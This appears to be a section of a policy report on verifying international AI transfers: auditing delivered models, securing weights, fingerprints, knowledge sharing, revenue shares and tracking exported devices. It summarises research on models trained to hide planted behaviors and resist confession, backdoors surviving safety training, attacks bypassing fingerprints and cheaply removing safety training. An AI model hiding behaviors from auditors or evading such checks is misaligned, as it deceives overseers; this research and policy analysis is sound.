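In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an auditor could identify a model's hidden behavior. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and trained them not to admit to it. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI auditor examined each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the examined model to continue,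 raised this to 58.0%.

The success rate depended heavily on how the developers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Tools that examine the inside of a model helped with some of the easier models, but on average they made the investigator slightly worse on those with the strongest training against confession. A state might do better with a more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model used in this experiment.

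A clean audit should therefore reassure a receiving state only a little. Suppose the state initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the sender planted a behavior in the model. If its audit finds 58% of planted behaviors and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4.5%. If the audit finds only 22%, the chance is still about 8%.

Retraining the model does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Microsoft cites work by Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors. The receiving state can instead limit what a backdoor could do, for example by having a model from another country check important advice.

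### Security levels for the delivered copy

After delivery, the sending state worries mainly that the model will be copied. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research organization RAND, is the usual starting point for judging protection. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights and sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

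| Level | Attack that the security should usually stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempt | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operation by a leading cyber power | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the strongest cyber powers | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

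RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that getting there would require help from national security agencies. A leading model would be an obvious target for the state operations that level 5 is meant to stop. Handing over a copy gives thieves a second target, and they can choose the easier one. If the sender protects its weights at level 4 and the receiver at level 2, the model is in effect protected at level 2.

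Later standards built on the same idea. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 recommended RAND security levels based on the dangerous abilities a model might have. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protection for the weights of Claude Opus 4, meant to stop most criminal attackers but not the most sophisticated state operations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published that July, asks companies to say which attackers, including insiders, their security should stop.

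All of these standards assume that the holder wants to keep the weights secret. That is a fair assumption about a company guarding its own product, but in a transfer, the receiving government may itself want an extra copy. A data center could meet a high standard against foreign hackers and still give the receiving state's intelligence service access to the weights. A sending state therefore needs some controls that the receiving state can't switch off on its own.

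### Controls on staff and networks

The simplest control is to give very few people access to the weights. A data center can ban personal storage devices, record what people do with the weights, and require two people to approve any access. For a transferred model, one of those two could work for the sending state. Inspectors can verify that such rules exist and test them by hiring people to try to get around them.

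Staff can also report violations. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple to set up, but note that their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a violation requires and how loyal they are. If each accomplice independently had a 10% chance of reporting the plan, the chance of at least one report would be 96% if moving a shipment of chips took 30 people, but only 19% if copying a model took two.

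Network controls can slow the theft of a model because the model is much larger than its answers. A public service that produces 10,000 words per second sends out only about 60 kilobytes per second. If equipment at the edge of the data center limited outgoing traffic to 100 kilobytes per second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take 116 days, even if the thief used the whole allowance. Anthropic's 2025 protections include limits of this kind.

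A patient thief could spread the theft over several months. Harack and colleagues also mention that a thief could hide data in details that look like random noise, such as the last digits of numbers or timestamps. A traffic limit also would not stop someone from carrying out a storage drive. The two states would have to guard the equipment jointly, because the receiving state could otherwise raise the limit or connect a second cable.

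### How confidential computing protects weights

The sending state might prefer that nobody in the receiving state ever has a readable copy. It can encrypt the weights and release the key only to a machine that keeps them hidden from its own operators. Confidential computing is meant to make this possible:

1. The receiving state stores the encrypted weights, which are useless without the key.
2. It starts an approved program in a protected part of the server, which the server's operating system and administrators cannot read.
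3. The hardware sends the sending state an attestation showing which program is running and that the protection is on.
4. The sending state checks the attestation and sends the key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected part.
5. The program decrypts the weights there and answers users' questions. Only the answers come out.

If somebody changes the program to save a copy of the weights, the attestation changes and the sending state withholds the key. The receiving state can keep its users' questions private, because the sending state does not see what happens inside the running program.

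Cloud companies offer this technology mainly to reassure customers who don't trust the company's administrators or the other customers. The receiving state is in a stronger position than either group because it owns the building and can take a server apart, with no customer watching and no deadline.

*TEE.fail*, a 2025 paper from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, reported that someone with physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract the secret keys that current Intel and AMD servers use for attestation. With those keys, an unprotected machine can pass for a protected one. The attack also undermines Nvidia's protection for AI chips, which depends partly on the server's main processor. Intel and AMD responded that they do not promise their products will withstand such physical attacks.

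A sending state that trusted a forged attestation would send the key to the weights to whoever forged it. The manufacturer could later cancel the stolen attestation key, but the receiving state would already have the weights. For now, confidential computing defends well against remote hackers and curious employees but poorly against a government that controls the machine. Physical measures such as seals and cameras would help, because the attacker has to open the server.

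Harack and colleagues set a more ambitious goal of letting the holder also prove what it had done with the machine without revealing its data. They know of no system that achieves this, but think states could approximate it by recording coded commitments to all the data in one jointly checked data center and examining the data later in another, on neutral ground. The scheme does not work by itself for a model that uses the internet, because data could leave through the outside connection, and this excludes many of the tasks governments now want AI to do.

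### Tying a model to approved hardware

New chips could be built to resist tampering by their owners. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, propose exporting models that run only on chips with a separate security processor and a tamper-proof enclosure. The security processor would handle encryption and check that the chip follows the agreed rules. If the enclosure detected an attempt to open it, it would erase the secret keys and disable the chip.

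If model weights were encrypted so that they ran only on approved chips, protecting the weights would largely mean protecting the chips. A thief could still copy the encrypted file but would need an approved chip to use it, and the sending state can count chips and check their locations.

Ammann and Dalrymple estimate that a three-year program costing about $30 million could produce a design mature enough for industry to take over. This is cheap compared with training a leading model, but the design would not protect chips already in use. The receiving state may also object to hardware that can disable itself, especially after the dispute over alleged kill switches in Nvidia's H20 chips.

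For AI-equipped devices, Harack and colleagues describe a stricter version that would tie one model to one device. The enclosure would supply the key, as a chip's hardware fingerprint can, and any damage would change the key. After loading the model, the manufacturer would blow fuses inside the device so that nobody could install another. Harack and colleagues call the idea speculative. Ordinary heat or vibration might alter the enclosure enough to destroy the key, leaving an honest owner with a useless device.

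The sending state may also want to check that the receiver has not altered the model, for example by removing its safeguards. Harack and colleagues suggest sending each machine a surprise calculation that it can finish in about 50 milliseconds only if the approved weights are already in memory. Loading them from storage would take seconds, so a machine running an altered model would answer too late. Nobody has yet designed a suitable calculation, and the check would cover only machines the receiving state has declared.

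### Fingerprints that identify a leaked copy

If prevention fails, the sending state will want to know whose copy leaked. A model fingerprint can help trace it. The developer trains each recipient's copy to give unusual answers to a different set of secret questions, and asks those questions when a suspicious model appears. A fingerprint is more durable than a hash, which is no use here because a thief can change it by altering one weight.

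Suppose an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the expected answer to any one question. If the chances are independent, its chance of answering five out of five correctly is 1 in a million billion. A few matches are therefore strong evidence that a suspect model is related to the developer's. The developer can ask the questions through an API, without seeing the suspect model's weights.

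In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues put 24,576 such fingerprints into a version of Llama with 8 billion weights without making it noticeably worse. Having many fingerprints helps because each question is no longer useful once a thief has seen it.

Later that year, Nasery and other colleagues tested whether fingerprints survive a thief's attempts to defeat them. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports that their attacks completely bypassed ten recent fingerprinting methods while keeping the models useful. Earlier tests had mostly looked at ordinary changes, such as further training. A fingerprint may therefore identify a careless reseller, but a sending state should not rely on it against an intelligence service.

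Developers can also compare a suspect model's weights with their own, without having planted a marker in them. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues tested 210 pairs of open models in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) and correctly identified every pair in which the models shared an origin. This requires access to the suspect model's weights, which a thief who sells only the model's answers would keep private. The comparison shows which model the thief started from, but not which recipient leaked it if all of them received identical copies.

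Planted fingerprints complicate the checks at delivery. If every recipient gets a slightly different copy, none of their hashes will match the hash of the model that outside experts tested. A fingerprint is also a backdoor, since a secret input triggers an unusual answer. Microsoft found in 2026 that its scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints. A receiving state that finds one can't easily tell whether it is harmless or part of something worse. The sender could declare that fingerprints exist and give the secret inputs to a neutral third party, which could examine them without revealing them to the recipient or a thief.

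Even a perfect fingerprint would work only after the weights had leaked. It might deter a government that values future deals, but it would not bring the weights back or reveal a copy used in secret.

### When anyone can download the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, every state gains access to them at once. No one is forbidden to hold a copy and no copies need guarding, so there is no protection to verify. The developer may attach license terms, such as a ban on certain uses, but it usually cannot see who is following them.

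Safeguards inside the model do not make up for this loss of control. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, the largest of which has 70 billion weights, for less than $200. Taking down the download page does not stop people who already have the file from sharing it, so the sending state's last real chance to control the model is before publication.

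Publishing a model gives the receiving state a copy that no foreign government can withdraw, and the state does not have to admit inspectors. It can also compare its file with everyone else's and benefit from outside researchers' tests, which can reveal real problems. For example, when Haselhorst and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 for censorship of sensitive political topics, their method ranked the relevant prompts well above chance. But a well-hidden backdoor is still hard to find in a published model, and many states may end up relying on the same flawed model.

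### The end of the US control on weights

US export law briefly had a special category for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security created it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and models. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the category, numbered 4E091, covered unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A data center with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about a month to do that many.

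In the rule, BIS anticipated that weights could be transferred without a developer selling a model abroad. Faegre Drinker describes a warning sign that BIS added for cloud companies in the United States. If such a company trained an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign business and gave the subsidiary the weights, the model might then be exported.

The threshold measured the effort of training rather than what the model could do, so it might have missed a smaller model distilled from a larger one. It also left out published weights, which anyone could already obtain.

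Companies were due to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026, and states that it had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster confirms that the rescission removed category 4E091.

The category therefore left no record of how officials would have checked a foreign holder's security. The US government can still restrict weights after the category's removal, and had used other export-control powers against Anthropic's models in June 2026. But US law no longer has a dedicated license to which officials could attach security requirements, so an agreement to hand over weights now has to set its own.

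## Knowledge, money and AI-equipped devices

A state that hands over a model can list who received a copy. If it trains a partner's engineers instead, the resource it transfers is knowledge, which inspectors cannot count. Money is the opposite case, because the sending state may not need to know what happens to it after payment. Devices such as drones and robots fall between these two cases, and governments have decades of experience tracking comparable goods because they export weapons.

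### Whether shared knowledge is true, and whether it is all there

Harack and colleagues distinguish between verifying that knowledge is authentic and verifying that it is complete, both of which a receiving state may want to do. Knowledge is authentic if it is true as far as the sending institution knows and comes from a process both sides agreed on. It is complete if the sender has withheld nothing relevant that the agreement obliges it to share. Nuclear inspectors make a similar distinction between correct and complete declarations. Before 1991, international inspectors regularly confirmed Iraq's declarations about its nuclear material while Iraq was running an undeclared weapons program.

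The most direct way to check authenticity is to repeat the work. Suppose the sender says that a new technique halves the computing needed to train a model. The receiving state can train two small models, one with the technique and one without, and compare how much computing each needed. But some techniques help only with very large models, and repeating the work at that scale may cost too much.

The receiving state could then question the researchers. Harack and colleagues think this can work when little is at stake but is very hard to make credible in a secretive setting. The receiving state could also ask for access to the computer systems where the laboratory records its experiments, or compare the finding with what its own intelligence services and other trusted states know.

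None of these methods shows that the sender held nothing back, because the technique may work as described while the sender keeps a better one for itself. Harack and colleagues suggest two partial remedies. The sender could show that all its relevant research takes place in a few facilities with a limited staff, and that everything they produce reaches the receiving state. This would not rule out a secret laboratory elsewhere. Alternatively, the receiving state could collect several kinds of evidence, on the assumption that the sender will find it hard to falsify them all consistently.

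Comparing sources can even give a rough estimate of what is missing. Suppose an agreement requires the sender to report AI accidents, and it reports 80. The receiving state has learned of 20 accidents from journalists and whistleblowers, and 16 of those are among the 80. The reports then seem to cover about 80% of all accidents, so there were probably about 100, and the sender left out about 20. This assumes that the sender is no more likely to report the accidents that journalists and whistleblowers reveal than any others. In practice a government has little reason to conceal what newspapers have already printed, so the sender probably left out more than 20.

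Governments have a poor record of reporting bad news. Harack and colleagues note that states have not consistently shared information during major health emergencies, despite the World Health Organization's rules, and that the Soviet Union tried to keep the Chernobyl meltdown secret.

Completeness matters more for some kinds of knowledge than for others. A tax office can be satisfied with a fraud-detection method that works, even if a better one exists. But a state that relies on a partner's list of known dangers may be harmed by one that is missing from the list.

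### Coded locks for Soviet and Pakistani weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. During the Cold War, the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union to help it keep central control of its weapons. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (Ding, 2024) studies such cooperation. Some of the sharing was public, as when the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, discussed the locks in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan in December 1962.

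The Soviet Union could take the idea and build its own locks, so it did not have to trust an American device. It also had little need for complete knowledge, since a working lock was useful even if the Americans had a better one. The United States had little to protect, because a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Sharing the idea still carried some risk, because a government that feels surer of its control over its weapons may spread them more widely or keep them closer to launch.

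In 2007 The New York Times reported that the United States had spent almost $100 million since 2001 helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons and material, with equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. The Bush administration had also debated sharing the coded locks with Pakistan, but decided against it. American officials had legal concerns, and Pakistan feared that the locks might let the United States block the use of Pakistani weapons. Pakistani officials have said that their country developed its own code locks.

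The two cases suggest that a receiving state can more easily trust a device it builds itself from a foreign idea than a finished device from abroad. A government could likewise adopt a published method for testing AI models without running any foreign software. This approach helps much less with chips or leading models, because very few states could build their own from a description.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the Soviet precedent to AI. The United States might want China's AI to be safer to protect itself, but technical help could also advance China's AI capabilities. RAND suggests that cooperating on risk-management procedures or incident reporting may be safer. That would reduce the protection problem but make completeness harder to verify, because China could test a safety technique, whereas neither country could easily tell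 whether the other had reported every incident. RAND also concludes that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation.

### People cannot return what they have learned

Training programs teach people skills that documents do not contain. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published descriptions alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built the laser. Running a large AI training job probably also depends on skills learned through experience, such as recognizing early that a run is going wrong.

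Harack and colleagues expect that states may find it somewhat harder to confirm that people have acquired a skill than to confirm that data are authentic and complete. The receiving state can give graduates a realistic job, such as setting up a cluster of chips and training a small model without their instructors. If 40 out of 50 succeed and could not do the job before, the program has taught them something. If only ten succeed, the teaching may have been poor, or the receiving state may have sent unsuitable students. A joint entrance test would help determine which, but it would not show whether the instructors had withheld their employer's best methods.

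After the training, Harack and colleagues would hold the receiving state to three duties. It must not pass the knowledge on without the sender's consent, it must keep it from forbidden uses at home, such as military work, and it must protect it against theft. The state can meet these duties partly through controls on personnel:

- The two states agree on a list of trainees and check their backgrounds.
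- Trainees may not take notes or storage devices out of the classroom.
- They report later changes of employer, foreign travel and offers of paid advice.

Inspectors can check that these rules exist and that people follow the visible parts of them. Payroll records can show that no trainee works openly for a weapons laboratory, but not what a trainee has told a former classmate in private. If inspectors do find a violation, the sending state can stop teaching, but the trainees will keep the knowledge they already have.

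Abdul Qadeer Khan's career shows how much damage one person can do. A Pakistani metallurgist, he worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a company involved in enriching uranium. He went home with designs for enrichment centrifuges and knowledge of who supplied the parts, and became a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear program. His network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Better security might have kept the designs in the Netherlands, but Khan would still have left with his experience.

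After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a center in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that they would be less tempted to sell their knowledge. A sending state that trains AI engineers could similarly help fund good jobs for them, which might also keep them in the receiving state. If 10% of the remaining trainees emigrated each year, 59% would be left after five years (0.9⁵), and the receiving state would have lost much of what it was promised without anyone breaking a rule.

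The sending state can also choose what to teach. AI methods quickly become public or obsolete, so the sender would lose little if a trainee passed on methods that were a year or two old. A course on those methods could still be valuable to a country with few AI engineers.

### Whether the sender paid the agreed share

Dennis and colleagues describe several ways to share the proceeds of AI. A state could pass on part of its AI companies' profits or of the tax it collects, give other countries shares in the companies, or pay into a global development fund. Recipients can quickly confirm from a bank statement whether a payment arrived, but not whether it was large enough.

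Suppose a sending state promises 2% of its companies' AI revenue. The companies report $50 billion, and the state pays $1 billion. If their true AI revenue was $70 billion, the state should have paid $1.4 billion. Harack and colleagues note that payments based on financial performance would require some verification of financial data, which they do not examine further. The terms of such payments may also be vague at first, as they were for the 25% that the US government wanted from H200 exports to China.

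Even honest companies may calculate the sum differently. If an office software subscription costs $30 a month and includes an AI assistant, the company has to decide how much of the $30 is AI revenue. A share of profits leaves more room for choice, because it also depends on costs. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, $40 billion in yearly running costs and $20 billion worth of chips would report a yearly profit of $5 billion if it spread the cost of the chips over four years. The same company would report about $6.7 billion if it spread the cost over six years. A 10% share would be $500 million in the first case and about $670 million in the second.

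A dishonest company could license its model to its own subsidiary abroad at a low price, so that most of the profit appears in a country outside the agreement. To detect this, auditors would have to examine these internal contracts, which contain commercial secrets. An independent accounting firm could examine them and report only the amount due, much as a technical check might report only "compliant" or "not compliant".

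Oil and mining offer a partial precedent. Under the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, companies publish what they pay governments, governments publish what they receive, and an independent administrator compares the figures. This can expose money that goes missing between company and government, but matching figures do not show that a company calculated its profit correctly.

The parties can avoid much of the difficulty by choosing a simpler basis for the payment. Revenue is easier to audit than profit, and total company revenue is easier to audit than AI revenue. A fixed yearly sum needs no audit, but it would not grow if AI became far more profitable, and sharing in that growth may be the reason for the agreement. Shares in a company are another option. A company normally pays the same dividend on every share of the same class, so it would struggle to cheat one foreign government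 without also cheating its other investors. But it may pay no dividend for years.

Harack and colleagues think the receiving state may not have to give any verifiable assurances about money unless the payment comes with conditions. Suppose a government receives $100 million for schools and can produce a receipt for every dollar. If it had already planned to spend $100 million of its own on those schools, it can now spend that money on its army instead. The sending state can compare the school budget with those of earlier years, but it cannot observe what the government would have spent without the payment.

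Money is also the only one of these resources that the receiver can fully give back after using it, because an equal sum is as good as the original. After a model is returned, copies may remain with the receiver.

### How the United States tracks exported weapons

One way a state can provide AI-equipped devices is to keep ownership and operate them abroad as aid, for example by sending robots to build infrastructure. It can later bring the devices home, but the receiving state may worry about what they record, since a drone surveying a route for a road also photographs whatever is beside it. If the sending state reveals technical details to address that worry, the receiving state may have to protect them.

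The sender can instead hand the devices over on the condition that the receiver does not pass them to another state. Harack and colleagues cite limits on the re-export of weapons as a precedent. US arms agreements prohibit using an item for an unauthorized purpose, transferring it to an unauthorized party, and failing to keep it secure. These prohibitions closely match the duties for shared knowledge.

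GAO's *Excess Defense Articles* (2025) explains how the United States monitors weapons and other equipment it transfers to foreign governments. Recipients need written consent from the State Department before they transfer an item, dispose of it or change its use. For most items, American officials stationed in the recipient country must observe at least one item or group of items each quarter. Nineteen types of sensitive items, including certain missiles and night-vision devices, require enhanced monitoring. Officials first record the serial number of every sensitive item. Each year they look at all of those still in the country and assess the security of the storage sites.

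The gap between the two levels is large. If 5% of a country's ordinary items had disappeared and officials looked for four randomly chosen items a year, they would have only a 19% chance of finding that any were missing (1 − 0.95⁴). In practice, officials do not choose at random, because they check items routinely during other duties. A full yearly inventory should reveal every missing item, if officials can complete it.

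After Russia's invasion in 2022, American officials had limited access in Ukraine to monitor the military equipment they had supplied. The Defense Department inspector general's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that in June 2023 inventories were overdue for 60% of the sensitive items subject to enhanced monitoring. The overdue items were worth $1 billion. By May 2024 the overdue share had fallen to 12%, worth $200 million, even though Ukraine had received many more such items. Better procedures helped, as did a decision to let Ukrainian forces take inventories themselves and report the results.

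Self-reporting is weaker than an inspection because the Prover collects the evidence about itself, but it was still far better than having no inventory. Equipment that other countries had passed on to Ukraine with American permission was a harder problem. The database had no inventory data for 30% of those items, because the Defense and State Departments had no agreement about notifying the officials in both countries of each approved transfer. The items would have been missing from the records even if the recipients had followed every rule.

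An overdue inventory does not mean that someone has diverted the item. Army Times' *Pentagon fell short in tracking $1 billion in Ukraine aid, IG finds* (2024) reports that the inspector general's earlier review found no diversion or misuse of the equipment. But the inspector general said that looking for diversion or misuse was outside the project's scope, so the result is not evidence that none occurred.

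Monitoring in Israel got worse over a similar period. *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025) describes the inspector general's findings. The Pentagon had records for 69% of the items under enhanced monitoring before the war in Gaza, but for 44% in November 2024. Investigators blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions. Officials also could not track 42 deliveries of more than four million munitions, because Israel had already sent much of the equipment into operations. The Israeli and Ukrainian percentages measure different things, so they do not show which country looked after its weapons better.

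### What happens after someone reports a violation

Finding a problem is of little use if nobody follows it up. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) examined a Defense Department list of 158 incidents that might have violated arms agreements, most of them reported from 2019 through 2024. The list did not show the status or findings of the State Department's investigation for 76 of the incidents. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019.

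In one neglected case, officials learned in 2022 that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The list gave the missile's serial number and showed the case as closed, but the official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated it. GAO also examined 12 incidents in detail and found that the United States had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 countries involved while the investigations were open.

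One reason for the delays is diplomatic. A Defense Department official told GAO that staff abroad might not report badly stored night-vision devices for fear of disrupting relations with the host country. The people who monitor a partner's compliance are often also responsible for maintaining good relations with it, and an AI agreement between allies would create the same conflict. A separate inspection office, with deadlines for investigating each report, would reduce this conflict.

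Whether a use counts as a violation also depends on the terms of the agreement. In one case, an aircraft may have flown for unauthorized purposes, but the State Department found no violation because the agreement had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use. GAO had warned in 2022 that American monitoring was not designed to detect misuse by the permitted holder. An inventory can show that a government still has its helicopters, but not how it has used them.

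The State Department's Blue Lantern checks on commercial arms exports had worse results in fiscal year 2024 than in 2025. More than a third of the cases closed in 2024 ended unfavorably, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*.

### Where drones and robots differ from older weapons

Inspectors could also keep serial-number inventories of AI-equipped devices, but the most valuable part of a device may be the model inside it. A receiving state could copy the model, return the device to storage and still pass every inventory. It could also install new software that gives the device a forbidden use, such as making a delivery drone follow people. Inspectors would need seals or attestation to detect that someone had opened the device or changed its software.

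Ordinary losses can also hide a sale. Suppose a country has 2,000 drones and 8% of them crash in a typical year. Reported losses would average 160, and random variation would often move the total by 12 or more in either direction. If an official sold 20 drones and reported them as crashed, the total of around 180 would look high but wouldn't prove anything. The sending state could require the wreckage, or at least the part with the serial number, but neither would be available for a drone that fell into the sea.

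Unlike older weapons, connected devices can report where they are, and the maker can sometimes disable them. In 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, in Ukraine. Some of it turned up in Chechnya, where the thieves could not use it because someone had locked it remotely. A sending state could lock a diverted robot remotely too, unless the new holder had disconnected it or replaced its software.

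The receiving state may see the same function as a threat, much as Pakistan feared a hidden block on its weapons. Large importers of technology have similar worries. In 2017 the US Army ordered its units to stop using drones from the Chinese company DJI because it was concerned about their cybersecurity.

Harack and colleagues are pessimistic about verifying how states use mobile devices for sensitive purposes. They rate the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of serious work. A deal for farm robots should be easier to verify, since the receiving state has less reason to keep inspectors off a farm than off a military base. In either case, a sending state can expect better evidence of who holds a device than of how the holder uses it.

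### The resources side by side

The last column of the table gives a judgment about a typical deal. A buyer that mainly fears a hidden function in a chip or a model would consider delivery the harder check, because nobody can currently rule out such a function. Otherwise, protection is the harder check for most resources. The exceptions are money, where the receiver may have nothing to protect; devices that the sender operates itself; and knowledge and training, where both checks are very hard.

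| Resource | What delivery must show | What protection must show | Can the sender recall it? | Harder check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | The right number and model, without tampering | The chips stay in approved places and serve permitted users | Only with the holder's help | Protection |
| Remote computing | The promised chips are available | The users are who they claim to be and stay within the limits | Yes, except for what users have already made | Protection |
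| Copies of models | The file is the agreed one and hides no harmful behavior | Nobody has made another copy | No | Protection |
| API access | The promised model gives the answers | Nobody resells access or trains a rival model on the answers | Yes, except for answers already sent | Protection |
| Knowledge and training | The knowledge is authentic and complete, and trainees have the skills | Nobody passes it on or puts it to a forbidden use | No | Both are very hard |
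| Money | The sender calculated the agreed share correctly | Usually nothing, unless the deal sets conditions | It can stop future payments and ask for an equal sum back | Delivery |
| Devices handed over | The devices work and contain no hidden functions | The devices and their software stay with permitted holders and uses | Sometimes, by disabling them remotely | Protection |
| Devices operated as aid | The devices do the agreed work and record nothing else | The receiver protects any technical details it learned | Yes | Delivery |

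## How the terms of the deal change what can be verified

A receiving state can obtain the same 10,000 AI chips under different contracts. One of its national companies may buy them, or a firm from the sending state may run them in a data center in the receiving state. The two states may instead put the chips in a third country and guard them together, or join other states in a project that owns them jointly. The contract determines who holds the records, whose police can enter the building, and what each side can do if the other breaks the agreement.

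| Arrangement | Who can inspect | Who can seize the chips | What the sender can do after a breach | What the receiver can do after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to a national company | The sender, if the receiver lets it in | The receiving state | Refuse further sales and support | Withhold payment, claim damages |
| Data center run by the sender's firm | The firm, every day | The receiving state, but only openly | Switch off the service | Fine the firm or take over the site |
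| Neutral site under joint watch | Both states | The host country | Withdraw its consent, which stops the chips | The same |
| Pooled project | All members, through the project's staff | The country where the site stands | Vote to suspend the violator | The same, or leave and stop paying |

### Selling the chips or running them abroad

After a sale, the receiving state's courts and police have final authority over the hardware. US export law still applies to it, but American officials need the owner's consent or the local government's help to enter the building where the chips are kept.

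The seller's main remedy is to refuse further business, which works slowly against chips already running. At the replacement rate recorded at the American supercomputing center, about 0.45% of chips a year, a fleet of 10,000 without spares would still have about 9,780 working chips after five years (10,000 × 0.9955⁵). The buyer would suffer more from losing access to newer models. The buyer's leverage is greatest before it pays. If the seller later stops providing software updates, the buyer can do little except sue, perhaps in a foreign court.

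If an American cloud company runs the chips instead, its employees control the access logs and know the customers. The US government can demand those records under its own law without sending anyone abroad. A smuggler who wanted to remove a few servers at a time would need help from the company's staff.

But the building still stands on the receiving state's territory. In July 2023 Russia took control of the local subsidiaries of Danone and Carlsberg, and a government could do the same to a data center. The operator might be able to erase its models and secret keys remotely, but the new occupants would have the chips. Such a seizure would be obvious, but the sending state has to judge beforehand whether the receiving state would risk their other dealings for 10,000 chips.

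US policy already favors this arrangement. The November 2026 rule requires licenses for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but according to Morrison Foerster it excludes qualifying operators headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the transactions. An American operator is easier to punish, but its nationality is weak evidence of honesty. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American company, with diverting servers to China.

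### Neutral sites and pooled projects

Both states can station guards and inspectors at a neutral site in a third country, and neither can remove the chips without crossing that country's border. The host could still seize the chips, so the two states would want a host that depends on both of them and a treaty that keeps the host's police out of the building. A nuclear precedent exists in Kazakhstan, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium, a reactor fuel, for countries whose normal supply fails.

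Joint control also lets either side stop the work. If the chips run only while both states consent, a dispute could stop them for a year. At the $31,000 per chip implied by the Super Micro case, 10,000 chips cost $310 million. If they lose a third of their value in that year, the dispute costs their owner about $100 million, even if the owner wins. The agreement could let undisputed work continue while an arbitrator decides, but the two states would have to define that work in advance.

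In a pooled project, states combine resources toward a common goal. Harack and colleagues rate such agreements as highly verifiable even today, because international institutions normally give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the common resources. Most precedents had low stakes, but the European Coal and Steel Community, founded in the 1950s, dealt with industries central to war.

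Suppose five states each pay for 2,000 chips in a joint project and receive a fifth of the computing time. Each member is then entitled to about 17.5 million of the project's 87.6 million chip-hours a year. Members can check the project's scheduling records to see whether any of the others have taken more than their share, but not to see what a member does with its results. If the project trains a model and gives each member a copy, every copy creates the same protection problem as a model that one state gives to another.

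Two nuclear projects show the limits of pooling. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together through Urenco. Although the three governments were friendly, A. Q. Khan obtained centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch subcontractor. In the 1970s Iran bought an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France, and lent the project $1 billion. After its 1979 revolution Iran received no enriched uranium from the plant, and it argued with France over the money until 1991. A receiving state that pools its resources should therefore ask who controls the site as well as how many votes it will have.

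### Whose inspectors do the work

In direct verification, inspectors from the sending state or an international body examine the chips. In indirect verification, the receiving state's regulator examines them and reports the results. The regulator has legal powers, speaks the language and can visit military sites closed to foreigners, but it works for the government whose compliance is in doubt.

The sending state can rely on the regulator for most inspections and repeat some of them itself. Suppose the regulator inspects 50 data centers and covers up violations at five. If foreign inspectors revisit ten sites chosen at random, they have a 69% chance of including at least one of the five. If the regulator has covered up violations at only one site, the chance is 20%. Indirect verification is therefore better at catching a regulator that hides violations at several sites than one that protects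 a single violator.

Argentina and Brazil combine the two approaches. Since 1991 their joint nuclear agency, ABACC, has sent inspectors from each country to the other's sites. The IAEA uses this work but draws its own conclusions. The exchange works partly because both countries have something to inspect. A state that only receives chips has no sites to visit in the sender's country in return, although it could ask to examine the factory or the software updates.

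The US government has tried to involve foreign governments in protecting chips. In 2024 it created a program that approved foreign data centers in advance, so that exporters could ship to them without a separate license for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country would have to assure the US government that the technology would be safe and secure. This assurance makes the host government a Prover alongside the company, which gives it a reason to supervise the company.

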